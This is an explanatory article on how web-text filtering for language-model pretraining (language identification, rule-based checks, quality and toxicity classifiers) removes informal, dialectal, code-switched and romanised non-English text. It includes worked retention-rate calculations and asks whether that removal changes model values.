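# How quality filters treat informal non-English text, and what that does to model values

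## How web text is filtered, and what counts as informal text

During pretraining, a large language model learns by predicting text from a very large corpus, most of which comes from the public web. Developers then train it further on instructions, preferences and reasoning tasks in a stage called post-training, which shapes how it answers. Before pretraining, automatic filters discard most of the web text developers collect. Much of the discarded text is spam, menus or duplicate pages, but some is forum threads, posts in dialect and messages that mix two languages. Researchers have begun to measure how often filters remove such writing compared with edited prose.

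How filters treat informal text could affect a model's values, meaning the norms and preferences it expresses or acts on, as distinct from its knowledge about cultures. People may well judge a family quarrel differently in a comment thread than in a newspaper column. If so, a filter that favours newspaper columns could change the model's values as well as its writing style. Most published tests of filters use English text, so their results may not hold for Hindi or Arabic.

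### The pipeline, step by step

A typical pipeline runs in roughly this order:

1. A crawler downloads web pages and stores them in an archive.
2. Text extraction strips out menus, code and layout and leaves the running text of each page.
3. Language identification labels the language of each text, usually with a confidence score, so that developers can drop pages below a cutoff.
4. Rule-based checks remove pages with telltale surface features, such as very few words or a great many symbols.
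5. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies.
6. A quality classifier scores each document by its likeness to examples that developers chose as good, or by a rating such as educational value.
7. A toxicity filter removes text that a word list or classifier marks as hateful, obscene or abusive.

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive that held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, 2024). *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) gives counts for an English pipeline of this kind. The institute began with 252.6 billion documents. Blocklists of web addresses, surface rules and language identification cut them to 38.8 billion, and deduplication cut those to 9.7 billion. The final training mix drew on about 3.15 billion web documents, or one in eighty of the original number. This reduction shows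 how much a pipeline can change the make-up of a corpus, but it doesn't measure how much informal text was lost, because the institute wanted only English and two thirds of the pages that passed the rules were exact copies.

Some of that change happens before any filter runs. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extraction tools on the same crawl and put each output through the same English pipeline. Of the pages that survived with at least one tool, 61% survived with only one. That figure covers pages of every kind, so it doesn't directly measure the effect on informal writing. One tool, jusText, focuses narrowly on full English sentences, while others also try to capture lists, tables and comments. Trafilatura's documentation suggests switching comments off for speed, which removes the reader discussion under an article before filtering begins.

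Surface rules are less neutral than they look, because several of the features they count are typical of edited prose. C4, an English corpus from 2020, excludes lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences, as Albalak and colleagues recount. A short chat exchange can easily fail both tests. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, with many of the thresholds for each language set from its Wikipedia, where one existed. This spares German pages from rules made for shorter English words, but it also makes an encyclopedia the standard for normal text, which could count against forum posts in any language.

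The team behind Apertus, a large open Swiss model project, extended its quality filter to far more languages within about a year but kept the same toxicity filters. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the team removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, including English. The team applied neither a toxicity filter nor a quality filter outside the 20 largest languages in its multilingual web data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the successor model, for which the team kept the toxicity filters and used a quality classifier to select the top-rated 10% of documents in each of 100 languages.

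Not every pipeline follows the order of the list. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates before applying their rules, mainly to test each rule on the finished data. The Arabic pipeline in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) applies its model-based filters last. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) Merged two steps for its Hindi corpus by having a language model judge educational quality and toxicity together.

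### Registers, dialects and mixed languages

"Informal text" means text in an everyday style, often with slang, dialect, non-standard spelling or conversational grammar. Five terms from linguistics help describe it.

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as news, forum discussion or instructions. The recipe line "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees" is in the register of instructions, and the post "mine came out soggy, any ideas?" is in the register of forum discussion.

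A dialect is tied to a region or a social group. Filter audits have mostly studied African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. In AAL, "she be working" means she works regularly, whereas "she working" means she is working now. A dialect can be formal or informal. People call a bus an *autocarro* in Lisbon and an *ônibus* in São Paulo, in both official documents and text messages. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which presents a corpus of European Portuguese, describes how multilingual datasets blur such regional variants.

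Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one text or conversation. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example *Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?* ("What do I have to do to get this loan?"), in which every word except "loan" is Hindi. Many researchers call a switch within a sentence code-mixing, and people commonly call the Hindi–English mixture Hinglish.

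The loan question is also romanised, meaning that it uses Latin letters for a language normally written in another script. For example, मुझे ("to me") becomes *mujhe*. Romanised writing and code-switching often occur together in South Asia, but either can occur without the other. If the speaker had used a Hindi word for "loan", the sentence would still be romanised.

Diglossia is the use of a formal written variety alongside everyday spoken ones. An Arabic newspaper would print *mādhā turīd* for "what do you want?", while someone in Cairo would say, and might type, *ʿāwiz ēh*. The two phrases share no words. Everyday written Arabic can therefore differ from the standard far more than casual English differs from edited English, so a result about English slang is a poor guide to informal Arabic.

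### Informal, non-English and low-quality

Text can be non-English, informal or of little use for training without being the other two, though the three properties often occur together in what a filter discards. A ruling by an Egyptian court is non-English, formal and useful. A careful forum answer about a broken boiler is informal and may be the best text on the subject. An advertising page can be in flawless English and teach a model almost nothing. The *Apertus 1.5* team trained its classifier specifically to reject what it calls "fluent but low-utility text".

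Non-English web text can be mostly formal, especially in the smallest languages. Penedo and colleagues counted each pairing of a language with a script separately, so Arabic in Latin letters has its own entry. In about 70% of their 1,868 pairings, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A developer could multiply these languages' share of a corpus and add very little everyday speech.

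Experiments also suggest that formality is a poor stand-in for quality, at least in English. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small models, each on up to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a single register, and compared them on standard benchmarks. The model trained on opinion text, a fairly informal register that includes reviews and opinion blogs, ranked fourth. The model trained on news did clearly worse, landing in the same lower group as the model trained on discussion forums, which are also informal. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they don't measure how well a model writes poetry or makes small talk.

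The properties get confused partly because of the word "quality". Albalak and colleagues point out that it has no clear definition for pretraining data, and that it usually means human-written text that has probably been edited, which hardly any informal text has. Some developers build this link between quality and editing directly into their filters. The scoring system in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, rates grammatical correctness alongside factual accuracy. Others weaken the link, as in *Olmo 3*, where the classifier's positive examples include answers from a forum for simple explanations and logs of real conversations with chatbots. Whether a quality filter works against informal text therefore depends on the filter and has to be measured.

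### Retention rates and how they multiply

The basic measurement is the retention rate, the share of documents a filter keeps, overall or within one group of texts. An invented example shows why each group's rate matters more than the overall rate.

Suppose a crawl yields 1,000,000 documents, 20% of which are informal. A quality filter keeps 4% of the informal documents and 11.5% of the rest. A toxicity filter then keeps 90% of the remaining informal documents and 99% of the remaining others.

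| Stage | Informal | Other | Informal share | Odds (informal ÷ other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 200,000 | 800,000 | 20% | 0.250 |
| After the quality filter | 8,000 | 92,000 | 8% | 0.087 |
| After the toxicity filter | 7,200 | 91,080 | 7.3% | 0.079 |

The quality filter keeps 10% of documents overall, but that figure doesn't show that the informal share falls from 20% before filtering to 8% after. The removal rates, 96% for informal documents and 88.5% for the others, also make the difference look small, even though the other documents are almost three times as likely to be kept.

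A simple rule lies behind the table. Let *p* be the informal share at the start, *a* the retention rate for informal text and *b* the rate for everything else. Out of *N* documents, the filter keeps *N* × *p* × *a* informal ones and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *b* others. Dividing the first by the second cancels *N* and gives the new odds:

new odds = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *a* / *b* = old odds × *a* / *b*

Each filter multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two retention rates. Here the ratios are 0.04 / 0.115, or about 0.35, and 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. Together they reduce the odds from 0.25 to 0.079, a share of 7.3%. A mild bias can also compound over several filters. Five filters with a ratio of 0.9 each would cut the odds by about 41%.

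The rule also explains why a harsh filter can leave the balance between languages unchanged. Keeping the top tenth of documents in every language, as the *Apertus 1.5* team does for 100 languages, removes 90% of each. Because the retention rates are equal, each language's share of documents relative to the others stays the same. The filter instead changes the mix of text within each language, for example by leaving Arabic with a smaller share of forum text and a larger share of newspaper text. When developers repeat favoured documents, the rule uses the average number of copies per document instead of the retention rate. Penedo and colleagues repeat some documents up to ten times in one step of their pipeline.

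Multiplying the ratios for the quality and toxicity filters gives their combined effect only if the toxicity filter's rates come from documents that have already passed the quality filter. If both filters penalise swearing, the first removes much of what the second would have caught, so multiplying two ratios from raw web text exaggerates the combined effect. The order of the filters can also matter. A fixed rule treats a page the same way at any point in the pipeline, but if a filter keeps the top tenth of pages, its cutoff depends on which pages remain.

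### Who wrote a text, how, and about whom

In a filter audit, researchers run filters on text whose origin, variety or subject they know, and compare how much of each kind the filters keep. An audit of one of these properties does not show how filters treat the other two.

An audit can group text by where its authors live. Albalak and colleagues summarise one such study of American high school newspapers, in which a quality filter preferred articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas. The students may all have written standard English, so differences in topic or polish might explain this preference just as well as dialect.

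Sorting by variety means classifying text by how it is written, regardless of who wrote it. The same survey warns that strict cutoffs in language identification can work against AAL because the detectors are biased against minority dialects. This problem would affect AAL dialogue written by a novelist who isn't a native speaker, but not a native speaker's job application in standard English.

Filters can also remove a text because of whom or what it mentions. C4 excludes every document that contains a word from a list of obscenities, and later work found that lists of this kind also catch legal and medical pages. They can even remove a news report about an assault because it quotes the attacker's slur. An audit that finds a filter removes many pages about a minority does not show that the filter removes writing by members of that minority, since other people write much of what mentions them.

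### From filtering to values

The case that filters change a model's values has four premises:

1. Filters remove informal, dialectal, code-switched and non-English text at higher rates than standard prose.
2. That text carries different norms.
3. The mix of pretraining text shapes a model's values.
4. Post-training does not erase the effect.

A training corpus with little informal text does not by itself establish that filters remove such text at a higher rate. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a study of how language models express obligation, describes the documented training mixtures as leaning heavily towards formal, edited prose. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Here Nor There*, note that multilingual models typically learn from mostly monolingual text. Filters might be responsible for these patterns, but so might the decision to add books and encyclopedias, or the fact that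 people do much of their informal writing in private messages that crawlers don't reach. Only a comparison of the same text before and after filtering can separate these causes.

Whether informal and formal text express different norms is also an empirical question. If people express the same views in slang as in formal prose, removing the slang makes a model somewhat less fluent but doesn't change its values. Even if the norms do differ, it is unclear whether a model is affected by the share of informal text in its training data or by the amount. In the invented example, the informal share drops by almost two thirds, but 7.3% of a trillion words is still 73 billion words, which may be enough to learn from. Post-training adds more uncertainty. Developers use it to change how a model answers, so it could hide a difference from pretraining, or the difference could still appear in situations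 that post-training didn't cover.

The evidence for all four premises must also be about the same kind of text in the same language. For example, high removal rates for AAL in an English audit and distinctive norms in a survey of Hindi comment threads would not together support a conclusion about either language, even if both findings were sound.

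## Language identification and mixed-language pages

Language identification determines which language's corpus a page enters, if any. The standard tools give each document a single label, which works much better for a German newspaper article than for a comment thread that switches between Hindi and English.

### How an identifier scores a page

Most large pipelines use fastText, a lightweight text classifier, or an identifier with a similar design. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, set out the calculation:

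1. The program splits the text into words, and each word into n-grams, which are short runs of characters. The three-letter n-grams of *karna* (Hindi for "to do") are *kar*, *arn* and *rna*.
2. Each n-gram has a vector, a list of numbers that the program learned from labelled text. The sum of these vectors represents the word. Frequent words also have a vector of their own, which the program adds in.
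3. The average of the word vectors represents the whole text.
4. The program multiplies this average with a vector for each language, which gives a score *s* for that language.
5. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a language = *e*^*s* for that language / sum of *e*^*s* over all languages

An invented phone review that switches between English and romanised Hindi might score 1.5 for English and 1.0 for Hindi. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to these powers gives 4.48 and 2.72. If all other languages together add 0.53, the total is 7.73, so the probability of English is 4.48 / 7.73, or 0.58, and that of Hindi is 2.72 / 7.73, or 0.35.

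Whether the review counts as English now depends on the cutoff. It passes at 0.50, the cutoff for every language in CC-100, an older multilingual corpus. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) reports the same cutoff for English text used to train search models. The review fails at 0.65, the cutoff for the English corpus FineWeb.

With an English cutoff of 0.50, the whole review enters the English corpus, including the Hindi. FineWeb's cutoff of 0.65 excludes it, but it may still enter FineWeb2, which Penedo and colleagues built from the pages that FineWeb's cutoff had excluded. They classified those pages with a second identifier, GlotLID, which has separate labels for different scripts of the same language. The review goes into FineWeb2's romanised Hindi section if GlotLID gives it that label with enough confidence. If GlotLID labels it English, it goes into neither dataset, because FineWeb2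 has no English section.

FineWeb2 sets a separate confidence cutoff for each language. The cutoff is the median confidence score of the language's documents minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. For Swahili, a cutoff of about 0.3 worked best, and even that removed almost 65% of the documents. Penedo and colleagues compared cutoffs by training small models on the filtered text and testing their knowledge, reading and common sense. Losing informal text would hardly change scores on these tests.

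Softmax gives the languages probabilities that sum to one, on the assumption that the text is in exactly one of them. An English probability of 0.58 is therefore not the share of words that are English. A page that is half Hindi and an English page full of unusual spellings can get the same score, in which case a cutoff keeps both or removes both.

Radoła and colleagues tested GlotLID on mixed sentences from eight language pairs. Its single label matched one of the two languages about 87% of the time, but could never name both. Using its top two labels produced the right pair for only 20% of the mixed sentences and added a wrong second language to every monolingual sentence.

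### Romanised and non-standard text

Romanised text is hard to identify even when it contains no English. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on Indian languages in which a fastText model reached nearly 99% accuracy in native scripts but 71.5% in Latin letters. Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart by script, but in Latin letters they share many words and even the same variant spellings, such as *sampoorn* and *sampuran* for "complete".

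Lower confidence makes such text more likely to be removed. The noisy version of MADLAD-400, a multilingual web corpus, has 22.6 million romanised Hindi sentences, and the clean version has 1.2 million. For romanised Bengali, the counts are 1.3 million and 12,000. Benton and colleagues don't give matching counts for native scripts, so these drops don't establish that cleaning removed romanised text at a higher rate than native-script text. They note that the problem can reinforce itself, because developers train new identifiers on corpora that earlier ones filtered. As a remedy, they trained a simple classifier on artificial romanised text with varied spellings. It scored 85.4%, compared with the previous best of 74.7%.

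Some pipelines exclude romanised text by rule. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a multilingual pipeline that requires a minimum share of characters in the expected script, such as Arabic letters for Arabic. Arabic typed in Latin letters would fail this test however confident the language identifier was. Yet the same pipeline accepts Arabic pages with no closing punctuation, because informal web text often has none.

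Standard tests probably make identifiers look better than they are on everyday writing. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to label lines of web text in 109 language varieties. They then compared eight identifiers on these lines and on older test sets, and concluded that existing tests overestimate accuracy on web pages for many languages. They note that even in English, identifiers do worse on social media and non-standard varieties. The team used existing identifiers to help find the sample, so the sample excludes text that none of them recognised.

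Human annotators also struggled to give each line a single label. Over half the lines with two conflicting labels were in Arabic, and annotators had labeled them as two different kinds of Arabic. When a line contained several languages and none dominated, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues kept a copy under each label.

### Measuring the mixture

Researchers can measure mixing by labelling every word and calculating the Code-Mixing Index, the percentage of words outside a sentence's main language. If a sentence has *N* words and *m* of them belong to its most common language, then:

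Code-Mixing Index = 100 × (1 − *m* / *N*)

The invented sentence *Kemarin saya sudah submit report tapi mereka masih minta revision* ("Yesterday I submitted the report, but they still asked for a revision") has seven Indonesian words and three English ones, so its index is 100 × (1 − 7/10) = 30. A monolingual sentence scores 0, and one split evenly between two languages scores 50.

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence that scored above 5 for language mixing. At that cutoff, one English word excludes any Indonesian sentence of fewer than 20 words. They removed about 48 million Indonesian sentences this way and kept 64 million.

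They wanted a clean monolingual corpus because they were training small bilingual models to study how the grammar of a first language affects English learned later. Stray English in the first-language text would have confounded the comparison. The 48 million figure therefore doesn't measure how much mixed text developers of general-purpose models discard. If anything, it suggests that a lot of mixed text gets past document labels, because the sentences came from FineWeb2 and had already passed its filters.

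There is similar evidence for European languages. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) searched a filtered sample of English, German, Spanish and French web text for documents that combined English with one of the other languages. These made up about 2% of the sample, and 72% of them contained code-switching, much of it from Pinterest, forums and product reviews. The category is broad and includes articles with foreign quotations. Nobody counted the mixed pages before filtering, so the 2% doesn't show what share of them the filter kept.

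Shao and colleagues then trained models with and without the mixed documents. Removing them all cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Restoring only the code-switched documents raised it to 12.4, while restoring only pages with the same content in two languages raised it to 20.2. Scores on reasoning tests barely changed. The experiment didn't measure values, but it suggests that a developer who looks only at benchmark scores would have little reason to keep code-switched text.

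### Loanwords in Kazakh

Any count of mixed-language text depends on how it treats borrowed words. Kazakh and Russian are a hard case because both use Cyrillic and everyday Kazakh is full of Russian loanwords. *Loanword or Switch?* (Savelyev, 2026) counts a message as mixed only if it switches between the languages at the level of clauses, and it treats established loanwords as Kazakh.

The message *Курьер молодец, уақытында әкелді* ("The courier is great, he brought it on time") is mixed, with a Russian clause followed by a Kazakh one. *Качествосы жақсы, арзан* ("The quality is good, it's cheap") is Kazakh, even though it uses the Russian word *качество* ("quality"), because the word carries the Kazakh ending *-сы* and the grammar of the sentence is Kazakh.

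Savelyev first tried a simple rule that marked a message as mixed if it contained both letters specific to Kazakh and letters specific to Russian. The rule flagged 27,628 of 241,576 Telegram messages. A hand check found that 460 of these actually switched languages, a precision of 1.66%. A developer who used this rule to clean a corpus would discard about 59 messages that don't switch languages for every one that does.

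Savelyev then labelled 3,076 messages by hand and trained a neural classifier that takes the whole message into account. On 461 test messages, it found 95% of the mixed ones, and 95% of the messages it flagged were mixed. It labelled 16,364 of 331,468 Telegram comments and online reviews as mixed, or 4.9%.

Even 4.9% may be too high. Mixed messages made up about a third of the test set but are much rarer in the full collection, so false positives make up a larger share of the messages flagged there. The classifier wrongly flagged about 8 of the 300 monolingual test messages. If its test error rates held across the full collection, the true share of mixed messages would be nearer 2.5%. Savelyev was also the only annotator, and other speakers might disagree with him about which words are loanwords and which are switches.

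Informal spelling also causes identification errors. Many people type *құдай сақтасын* ("God forbid") as *кудай сактасын*, without the special Kazakh letters. One identifier labelled the standard spelling Kazakh and the informal one Kyrgyz.

### What remained in a Slovak corpus

Slovak has a similar problem with Czech, because some sentences are correct in both languages, such as *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"). *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) tested 655 such sentences on four common identifiers that return only one label per sentence. OpenLID labelled 91% of them Czech and GlotLID 83%, but fastText's own model labelled them Slovak more often than Czech.

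Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, audited the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2. They gave a language-model agent read-only access to the corpus and asked it to find systematic defects, without specifying any kind of defect. In each of three runs, the agent could read up to 300 documents before writing rules to select faulty ones. A native speaker judged samples without knowing how the researchers had chosen each document.

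| Documents selected | Share of corpus | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated content farm | 5.32% | 74% of 19 |
| Adult spam (three overlapping rules) | 0.20–0.39% | 83–100% of 12–20 per rule |
| Three extra identifiers all return Czech | 0.17% | 81% of 21 |
| The same, without the content farm | 0.12% | 53% of 17 |
| Suspected machine-translated sites | 0.28% | 7% of 14 |
| Random comparison sample | – | 8% of 25 |

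The content farm's pages had an average language identification score of 0.98, so a high score does not indicate that a person wrote the page. The agent was not essential to the discoveries, since the same language model, when shown 300 documents with low identification scores, produced more confirmed rules than any of the agent's runs.

The 0.17% is a poor estimate of how common code-switching is in Slovak. The agent described it as Czech–Slovak code-switching and the 0.12% as mislabeled Czech text, but the table shows that the second rule is the first with the content farm removed.

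Under the guidelines, the native speaker had to label Slovak text as Slovak even if it was informal, misspelled or missing diacritics. But a document with substantial amounts of both Czech and Slovak counted as faulty, however natural the mixture.

The identifiers handled informal Slovak less well. In a pilot run, the agent reported that all three extra identifiers labelled informal Slovak without diacritics as Czech. It estimated that about half the documents they agreed on were not faulty, and the native speaker's 53% for the narrower rule fits that estimate. Deleting everything the three identifiers label Czech would therefore remove some genuine Slovak. The published results don't show how many of the eight sound documents in that sample were informal.

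Šuppa and colleagues could examine only text that had survived filtering. If GlotLID had labelled an informal Slovak post as Czech, the post would have gone to the Czech corpus or been discarded. The audit can't show how often this happened, so it provides no retention rate for informal Slovak.

### Identifying languages word by word

Token-level identifiers label each word or piece of a word separately. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covers 111 combinations of language and script. The model was trained first on 123 million monolingual examples and then on about 634,000 mixed ones. Some of the mixed examples replace English words with their borrowed forms in other languages, or the reverse, to teach the model to tell loanwords from English words.

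On a test covering 11 language pairs, MixLID labelled 93.2% of tokens correctly, against 71.6% for the next best system. For Indonesian–English, the figures were 92.1% and 38.0%. Part of this lead may be because Hong and colleagues also trained MixLID on text from the same collection as the test. On a second test, the gap was smaller (94.5% against 85.6%).

Running an ordinary identifier on one word at a time works poorly. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words. They trained a new fastText model on both single words and sentences, and added a method that finds the best overall way to assign the words in a sentence to languages. The combined system identified the right pair of languages for 54% of mixed sentences, compared with 30% for GlotLID combined with an earlier method. But it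 took about 25 seconds to process 80 short sentences on a desktop computer. At that speed, 64 million sentences would take more than seven months.

No large pretraining pipeline appears to use token-level identification yet, though developers of closed models publish too little about their filters for us to be sure. FineWeb2 assigns one main language to each document. Penedo and colleagues rejected identifiers based on Transformers, the type of neural network behind MixLID, because they were too slow and took too much compute at that scale. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a smaller corpus of South African languages with labels for lines as well as documents, but a line that switches languages is still labeled only with its dominant one.

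Word-level labels would let developers recognise mixed text, which they could then protect or remove. Issam and colleagues labelled individual words to delete sentences that mixed languages.

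## What quality classifiers learn to prefer

Pages that pass language identification and the surface rules then go through a quality classifier, which often keeps only about a tenth of them. Which pages it keeps depends on how developers define quality, and published pipelines have used four main definitions: similarity to Wikipedia, books and popular web pages; low perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia; educational value; and similarity to helpful answers.

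An invented forum reply about a dishwasher helps compare the filters: *ok so mine did this too, wasnt draining at all. turned out the lil filter at the bottom was full of rice lol. pull it out n rinse it, ur good*. The advice is sound and the style is informal. The predictions below are based on how each filter works, not on measured scores. They also treat the reply as its own page, though a real classifier would usually score the whole thread.

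### Likeness to Wikipedia, books and linked pages

OpenAI used this definition for its language model GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how the company cut 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell reference texts from ordinary web pages, then used it to give each page a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembled the references.

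The references were Wikipedia, books and WebText. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes WebText as pages outside Wikipedia that were linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of net upvotes. WebText therefore contains the linked pages but not the Reddit discussions about them.

OpenAI didn't set a fixed cutoff. It drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution, which mostly gives small numbers and occasionally large ones, and kept the page if the number was above 1 − *s*. This works out as:

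probability of keeping a page = 1 / (2 − *s*)^α

OpenAI set α to 9. At that setting, a page with a score of 0.9 has a 42% chance of being kept, a page with 0.5 has a 2.6% chance, and a page with 0 has a 0.2% chance. A lower α keeps much more unusual text. *The Pile* (2021), which presents an open training corpus, reports that a rebuilt version of the filter would keep 6% of pages at α = 9. The team chose α = 3, which kept 24%, because it needed a corpus of a certain size. This change raises the chance of keeping a page with a score of 0 from 0.2% to 12.5%.

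The dishwasher reply would probably score low because of its wording. "Lil", "ur" and "lol" are rare in encyclopedias and books, and even with those words corrected, the reply would still be a chatty first-person story. The topic should matter less, since Reddit users link to repair guides too. With a score of 0.1, the reply would have a 0.3% chance of being kept.

### Perplexity under a model of Wikipedia

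Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, scored web text with small language models that they had trained on Wikipedia, one for each of 48 languages. Each model predicts a token from the four tokens before it. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token | four tokens before it) )

If a model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If two of the ten are slang or misspellings with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, the perplexity rises to about 630. The formula averages over tokens, so a text doesn't score badly just for being short. In the dishwasher reply, the spelling would raise the perplexity the most, followed by conversational phrases such as "ok so mine".

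Wenzek and colleagues split the text in each language into three equal parts by perplexity. The third with the lowest perplexity contained news and other well-written text. The third with the highest perplexity contained lists of keywords, but also valid text with a vocabulary unlike Wikipedia's, such as speech-like blog comments and specialised forums full of jargon. Wenzek and colleagues deleted none of it, because they thought some could be useful for specific applications. CC-100 was built with the same pipeline but includes only text with low perplexity.

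### Educational value

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, in four steps:

1. They asked Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching up to grade-school level.
2. They trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings, because running Llama on every page would have cost too much.
3. The small model scored all of FineWeb, and they rounded each score to a whole number.
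4. They kept pages with a score of 3 or more, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

Under the rating instructions, a page gets its first point for basic information on educational topics. To score 3, it must be coherent and introduce "key concepts relevant to school curricula". The dishwasher reply would lose most of its points because of its topic, and a flawless repair manual might fail too. Three short sentences can hardly introduce a key concept, even though length isn't a criterion. Penedo and colleagues found that the classifier strongly favoured topics such as education and history, and reduced the share of text about business, entertainment and travel.

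Style also affects the score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, keeping every fact and roughly the same length, and then scored both versions. A chatty tea review rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which passes FineWeb-Edu's filter after rounding. A post inviting readers to reply with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, which still fails. A lesson on binary code scored about 4.2 in both versions.

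The rewriting lifted between 5% and just over 7% of pages past a cutoff of 3, depending on which of three educational classifiers scored them. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose only from 1.19 to 1.49, so style alone doesn't explain why most pages fail. The rewriting also changed spelling, grammar, headings and point of view together, so it's unclear from this experiment which of them matters most.

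Part of the problem is the ratings the classifiers learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages using the same instructions as a Llama model. They chose the pages from those whose scores changed most when rewritten. The students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's.

### Likeness to helpful answers

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared filters for a dataset known as DCLM. The best was a fastText classifier trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were ordinary web pages, and half were positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The filter kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores.

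To test the choice of positive examples, they trained models with 7 billion parameters on text that different versions of the classifier had selected:

| Positive examples | Core score (22 tasks) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, linked pages and books (as for GPT-3) | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Linked pages | 34.7 | 25.0% |

A core score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and guessing scores about 25% on it.

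The dishwasher reply would probably score highest under this filter, because it explains how to do something and ELI5 answers can be casual. Its format would lower its score, since it has no question and isn't laid out like a chatbot's answer. Its spelling would too, because "ur" and "lol" are probably rarer in the positive examples than on the web overall.

Using forum posts as positive examples doesn't guarantee that forum text will score well. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show why. With equal numbers of positive examples and ordinary pages, an ideal classifier gives a document this score:

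score = *g* / (*g* + *w*)

Here *g* is the share of positive examples that are of a given kind, and *w* is that kind's share of the web. Suppose chatty repair tips make up 2% of the positive examples and 4% of the web. Their score, *g* / (*g* + *w*), is 0.02 / 0.06, or 0.33. If chemistry explanations make up 1% of the positive examples but only 0.1% of the web, their score is 0.01 / 0.011, or 0.91. The repair tips are twice as common as the chemistry explanations among the positive examples, but they score far lower because they are 40 times as common on the web.

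### Which filters developers use now

The GPT-3 and CCNet filters are mostly no longer used, although Meta still used Wikipedia as the standard for its first Llama model in 2023. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) report in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* that the second release of their web corpus replaced language-model scores with a simpler rule-based score.

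Educational and answer-based classifiers remain in use. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models, lists OpenHermes, ELI5 and synthetic textbook-style writing among the positive examples for its filter. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, which covers Arabic models, reports trials of both a fastText classifier and an educational one. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adapts the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to other languages. The filters behind closed models may differ.

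### The case for these filters

Quality classifiers produce large gains on benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues trained two 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and one on FineWeb-Edu, which is FineWeb filtered for educational content. The filter raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a test of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

The filters also reduce the computation needed for training. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best dataset on that test, needed 300 billion to reach similar accuracy. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on DCLM data with some added code and mathematics, and it scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

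Asking people which pages look good might not help either. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking training data.

### The circularity objection

All of these gains are on benchmarks, and many benchmarks resemble the text the filters select. MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects text suited to school teaching. Higher scores may therefore show only that a model was trained on more text in the style of the test.

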